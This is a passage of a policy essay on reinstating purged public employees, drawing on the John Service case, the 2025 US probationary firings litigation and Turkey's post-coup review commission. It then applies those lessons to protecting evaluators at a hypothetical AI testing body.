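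The judges did not decide whether Service was loyal, although the appeal brief in *John S. Service v. John Foster Dulles* (1956) had also sought to have all material suggesting a reasonable doubt about him removed from the department's records. An employer that loses on procedural grounds can still hint that it was right on the facts, so the wording of the record matters to a reinstated employee.

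Service was 42 when he lost his post and 47 when he won in court. For much of that time he worked for a steam equipment manufacturer in New York. The State Department took him back but gave him administrative work, then sent him to Liverpool as consul. He retired in 1962 without another promotion. The court had restored his career on paper, but the department permanently lost his expertise because it never had him work on China policy again.

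Two years later, in *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to an Interior Department employee whom the department could have dismissed without any reason. Because the department chose to act on security grounds, it had to follow its security procedures. It had not, so the Court ordered his reinstatement but left the department free to dismiss him again by lawful means.

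These cases still matter for AI evaluators in the US government. An evaluator whose post the president has moved into Schedule Policy/Career depends largely on her agency's own rules for protection. She can cite *Service* if the agency breaks those rules, but the case helps her much less if the agency rewrites them first.

### A fast court order: the probationary employees of 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration moved to dismiss roughly 25,000 federal probationary employees, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Trump administration unlawfully directed mass US worker terminations, judge rules* (2025). On February 14 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to dismiss everyone on probation whom they had not identified as essential, and sent agencies a template termination letter. Unions alleged that the letter falsely gave performance as the reason for each dismissal.

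Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ordered reinstatement 27 days later, on March 13. His order covered the departments of Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Interior and Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025). In a separate case brought by states, Judge James Bredar in Maryland ordered reinstatement at eighteen agencies, including the Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre. Bredar later limited his order to people who lived or worked in the 19 states that had sued and Washington, D.C., according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Supreme Court pauses ruling requiring rehiring of 16,000 probationary workers* (2025).

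The government called Alsup's order "intolerable". According to CBS News, its lawyers argued that agencies might even need his permission to dismiss a reinstated employee for new misconduct. The plaintiffs replied that rehiring was a large task only because the government had unlawfully dismissed so many people.

On April 8 the Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order, which rested on claims by nine non-profit organisations that the loss of staff would harm services their members used. The justices thought those claims too weak to give the organisations a right to sue, and did not decide whether the dismissals were legal. A day later an appeal court suspended the Maryland order, partly because the government was unlikely to recover the wages it paid in the meantime. The Commerce Department promptly dismissed returned probationary staff again.

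Alsup's order had lasted 26 days and covered about 16,000 people, but for many of them "reinstatement" meant only paid leave. The Supreme Court's decision left employees at the six departments on leave for the time being, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court blocks order requiring Trump administration to reinstate thousands* (2025). Some agencies put people back to work, and others dismissed them again. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how many lost their jobs after the Supreme Court acted, so any precise figure for those who stayed is suspect.

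In his final ruling on September 12, Alsup found that the Office of Personnel Management had acted unlawfully, but he did not order reinstatement. Government Executive (2025) quotes his explanation that the Supreme Court had rejected such relief and that "too much water has now passed under the bridge". Some employees had new jobs, and some posts no longer existed. He ordered agencies to send each person a letter by November 14 stating that the dismissal had not been for poor performance.

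His belief that people had moved on was only partly right. Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of respondents in new jobs earned less than before. The people who answered may have been unhappier than those who did not, but many would presumably have welcomed an offer to return. Reinstatement was evidently still practical where an agency wanted it. Foley's *These federal employees were purged by DOGE* (2025) reports that, in the same month as the ruling, the General Services Administration asked hundreds of former employees who had managed government offices to return after about seven months away.

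Probationary employees now have even less chance of being reinstated on appeal. A rule that took effect on September 2, 2026 severely limits their appeal rights, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. A Senate bill would give them a statutory right to the same or a similar post, with back pay, if they were among 15 or more dismissed within 30 days, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to require the reinstatement of recently terminated probationary Federal employees*. The threshold applies across a whole agency, so a small testing centre's staff could qualify if their parent department had dismissed enough people elsewhere.

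### An appeal body: Turkey after 2016

After the attempted coup of July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed public employees through emergency decrees that ended with long lists of their names. Amnesty International's *Purged Beyond Return?* (2018) counts 129,612 people dismissed, of whom later decrees reinstated 3,799. The government blamed the coup attempt on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and wanted to remove them quickly. But the decrees gave no individual reasons, and Turkish courts said they had no power to hear a challenge.

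Under pressure at home and abroad, the government created a commission in January 2017 to review the dismissals. It took its first applications that July and began issuing decisions in December, 17 months after the first decree dismissals. In June 2017, before the commission had decided any cases, the European Court of Human Rights told a dismissed primary school teacher to apply there first, The Globe Post (2017) reported. The court then rejected thousands of similar applications for the same reason.

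The commission had accepted 17,960 applications and rejected 109,332 when it closed in January 2023, according to Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper. The acceptance rate was about 14 per cent, though a few applications came from closed organisations. In October 2018, after 36,000 decisions, the rate was only 6.4 per cent, so applicants who waited longer did better on average, perhaps because some had been acquitted in the meantime. In the 109 cases Amnesty studied, people waited 7.5 to 21 months between dismissal and decision, but many others waited much longer. Four academics who had signed a peace petition had waited some five years since their dismissal when the commission refused them, Alan reports in *Turkey's state of emergency commission dismisses 4 peace academics' applications*.

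The commission was not independent of the government whose decisions it reviewed. The president and two ministers chose five of its seven members, and a council widely thought to be under government influence chose the other two. The president's office could remove a member by opening an investigation into suspected links to a banned group. A member who accepted too many applications therefore risked facing much the same accusation as the applicants.

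The commission's procedure made it hard to correct a mistake. Applicants could not see the evidence beforehand, call witnesses or speak at a hearing. In 62 of the 102 refusals Amnesty read, the commission relied partly on deposits at a bank linked to Gülen. It assumed that each customer had deposited money in response to Gülen's call to support the bank. One teacher had made his deposit 14 months after the call, when a state regulator had already taken over the bank.

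The commission said that it had examined every case individually and given reasons. More than half of the rejected cases involved people whom criminal courts had sentenced to prison, and the commission accepted 1,956 people whose spouses it had refused, so it did not simply treat whole families as guilty. This counts against the charge that it approved everything the government had done, but less than it seems to, because at least 23 of the 28 convictions in Amnesty's sample were still under appeal, and 22 of the people refused had never faced a criminal investigation.

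People who won reinstatement often returned on worse terms than before. Managers came back in non-management posts, and academics could not go back to the university that had dismissed them. A law of July 2018 let a minister send senior police officers, soldiers and diplomats to a "research centre" without giving a reason. Reinstated people received back pay without interest and could not sue for further compensation. Anyone who did not take up the new post within ten days lost the post and the back pay.

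Rejected applicants could go to special courts in Ankara, then to higher courts and finally to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In one such dispute, over a dismissal from a state research centre for information security, the Strasbourg court found that Turkish courts had not properly examined the case, according to Turkish Minute's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal*. That centre is probably the closest of these workplaces to an AI testing body. Others are still waiting. The European Court of Human Rights' *Special measures for administrative processing of a possible large influx of applications* (2025) sets out how the court planned to handle a possible surge of cases from dismissed Turkish officials in 2026, almost ten years after the coup attempt. Bosnia's refused police officers, who had no independent appeal, had a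 similar wait.

### Years to remedy and share restored

| Case | Time from removal to remedy | Share restored | What they got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, new law | About 6 years | Most of those eligible, by post or pension | Often a comparable post |
| John Service, court order | 5.5 years | One man who sued | A job without influence |
| US probationary staff, first order | 27 days | Order covered about 16,000 of 25,000 | Often only paid leave, for 26 days |
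| US probationary staff, final ruling | 7 months | None by court order | A corrective letter |
| Turkey, appeal body | From 7.5 months to more than 5 years | 14% of applications | Back pay, sometimes a lesser post |

Reinstating a high share of the people removed is not necessarily a good result. West Germany restored some people who should have stayed out of senior posts, while Turkey probably refused many who had done nothing wrong. Service's case is also not typical, because most people who lost their jobs over doubts about their loyalty never reached the Supreme Court.

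Quick remedies did not always last. Alsup acted within a month, but his legal basis failed on appeal. Service won a final victory, but too late to save his career. An appeal body with clear legal powers could in principle be both quick and final, but Turkey's was slow and its decisions were not final.

Delay does more harm in a field that changes within months. In the hypothetical body, each specialist works on about six evaluations a year. A specialist who is away for 27 days misses less than half an evaluation, one away for seven months misses three or four, and one away for five and a half years misses 33. Assuming that half the tests she knows go out of use each year, she would know about two-thirds of the current ones after seven months and about 2 per cent after five and a half years. Her general judgement would last longer than her knowledge of particular tests, but she would return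 to models she has never examined, and colleagues would have to train her much like a recruit.

Back pay makes up for only some of this. On a salary of $150,000, five and a half years of back pay would come to $825,000 before deducting other earnings, and the body would have paid her successor as well. If she lost her job for warning that a model was unsafe, the developer would have released and replaced that model long before a ruling in her favour, and the public would have gone without her warning when it mattered.

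New leaders can avoid most of the delay by keeping posts open until appeals end. In the hypothetical body's timetable, appeals finish eight weeks after the last decisions. If the panels dismissed six people, the body would lose about 11 person-months of work by holding all six posts until then, less than it loses when one specialist leaves. The body could appoint temporary replacements and suspend the six people's clearances instead of cancelling them, so that anyone who won an appeal could return to work the following Monday.
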